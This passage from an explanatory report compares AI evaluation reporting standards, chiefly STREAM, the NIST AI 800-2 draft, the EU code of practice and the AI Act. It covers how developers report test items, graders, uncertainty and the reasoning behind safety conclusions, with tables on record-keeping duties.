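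STREAM is a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. It lists what to report about the test items: how many there are, how experts wrote and checked the answers, and at least one example with its answer. One example shows readers what kind of knowledge the test requires, but the developer can choose a flattering one. Five random samples, as in the EU code, are harder to manipulate and show more about typical items.

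The checklist is especially thorough on graders. If people graded the answers, the report should describe their qualifications, their instructions and how far they agreed. If a judge model graded them, the report should identify the model and describe the grading process and how the developer validated it. These details give readers some basis for estimating the grader's error rates, but an overall agreement figure can't replace the full table of verdicts.

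STREAM also asks for the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. It doesn't ask for the result of each item, so a reader couldn't recompute the interval to account for clusters of related questions. Omitting these results may be reasonable for tests about weapons, where the items themselves can be dangerous, but it would be harder to justify for tests about refunds.

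The NIST draft covers three stages: choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose of the test, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It advises testers to quantify statistical uncertainty, share details of the test and its data, and qualify their claims. It helps testers more than STREAM does in deciding what to measure, but leaves more to their judgement about what to publish. A buyer could therefore use STREAM's questions about graders almost unchanged, while a company planning a test would get more from the NIST draft.

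| | STREAM | NIST AI 800-2 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Checking a published report | Planning, running and reporting a test |
| Items | Number of items, and how experts checked the answers | Choice of a benchmark that fits the purpose |
| Graders | Separate questions for human graders and judge models | Scoring treated as part of the test's design |
| Uncertainty | Number of runs and a confidence interval or similar measure | Statistical analysis of uncertainty |
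| Examples | At least one item with its answer | General advice to share details and data |

Neither the AAIMES Network's minimum list for evaluators nor STREAM requires item-by-item results. But even modest standards would improve on current practice, since the *Evaluation Cards* audit found that most published results did not report basic settings.

### From results to conclusions

A company can report its test carefully and still not explain why the result supports its claim. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), Righetti, who later helped to write STREAM, argued that OpenAI's results did not clearly establish its conclusion that o1-preview couldn't meaningfully help novices make chemical and biological weapons. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman argued that models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often did well on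 tests of dangerous knowledge, and that the companies usually didn't explain why they still concluded the models were safe enough.

A result supports a conclusion only if a different result would have counted against that conclusion. Suppose a company announces that its refund agent is ready for use because it scored 90%. If the company would have announced the same thing at 80% or 70%, the score played no part in the decision. A reader can't rule this out unless the company says, preferably before the test, what score would have led it to decide that the agent wasn't ready.

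STREAM addresses this criticism by asking developers to state which results would indicate a dangerous capability and how the actual results led to their conclusion. The EU code similarly requires a Model Report to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This is close to what the critics wanted, but the detailed version goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

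Developers can publish a threshold or describe in general terms how they weighed the evidence, although they have some reason not to be more specific. Decisions about a new model rest on many tests, expert opinion and the strength of its safeguards, so a single score may not settle the matter. A detailed account of which steps in making a weapon a model gets wrong could also help an attacker. A developer can also take precautions when it is unsure, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because its tests couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

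### What no instrument yet requires

The table shows how close the laws and the code come to requiring item records. It leaves out the voluntary reporting standards and the two settlements, each of which covers one company.

| Instrument | How long companies keep the records | Who can see them | Are item records covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, test documentation | 10 years after the system goes on sale | National authorities, on request | Probably, if "test logs" means a log of each case |
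| EU AI Act, operating logs | At least 6 months | National authorities, on request | Partly, since the log need not contain every input and output |
| EU code of practice | 10 years for descriptions of tests and results | AI Office; a summary for the public | At least five random inputs and outputs per relevant test, more on request |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | While the model was in use, plus 5 years | No stated right of access to test records | Unclear |
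| RAISE Act, as amended | 5 years for redacted text | The public, for summaries | No |

None of these instruments gives a buyer the right to see the result of every test item. The AI Act comes closest to making companies keep these results, but only an authority could demand them, and the duty doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. For an ordinary product like the refund agent, none of the instruments requires the company to keep item results unless it uses them to support an advertisement.

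None of the laws expressly requires a company to store each of the grader's verdicts with the reason for it, or to record later changes. A company could meet the EU code's minimum of five inputs and outputs per test and leave the AI Office unable to tell which of the five the company's grader had passed.

The laws also don't require a company to give a confidence interval with an advertised accuracy figure, to run each task more than once, or to register its definition of failure before the test. The EU code mentions statistical power and repeated runs, but only as examples of good practice for a few very capable models.

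The EU code requires signatories to report serious incidents and their causes. From 2028, New York's new office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with aggregated information about critical incidents. Neither set of rules requires developers to report how many tasks their models performed in the same period, so officials will be able to count the incidents but not calculate a failure rate.
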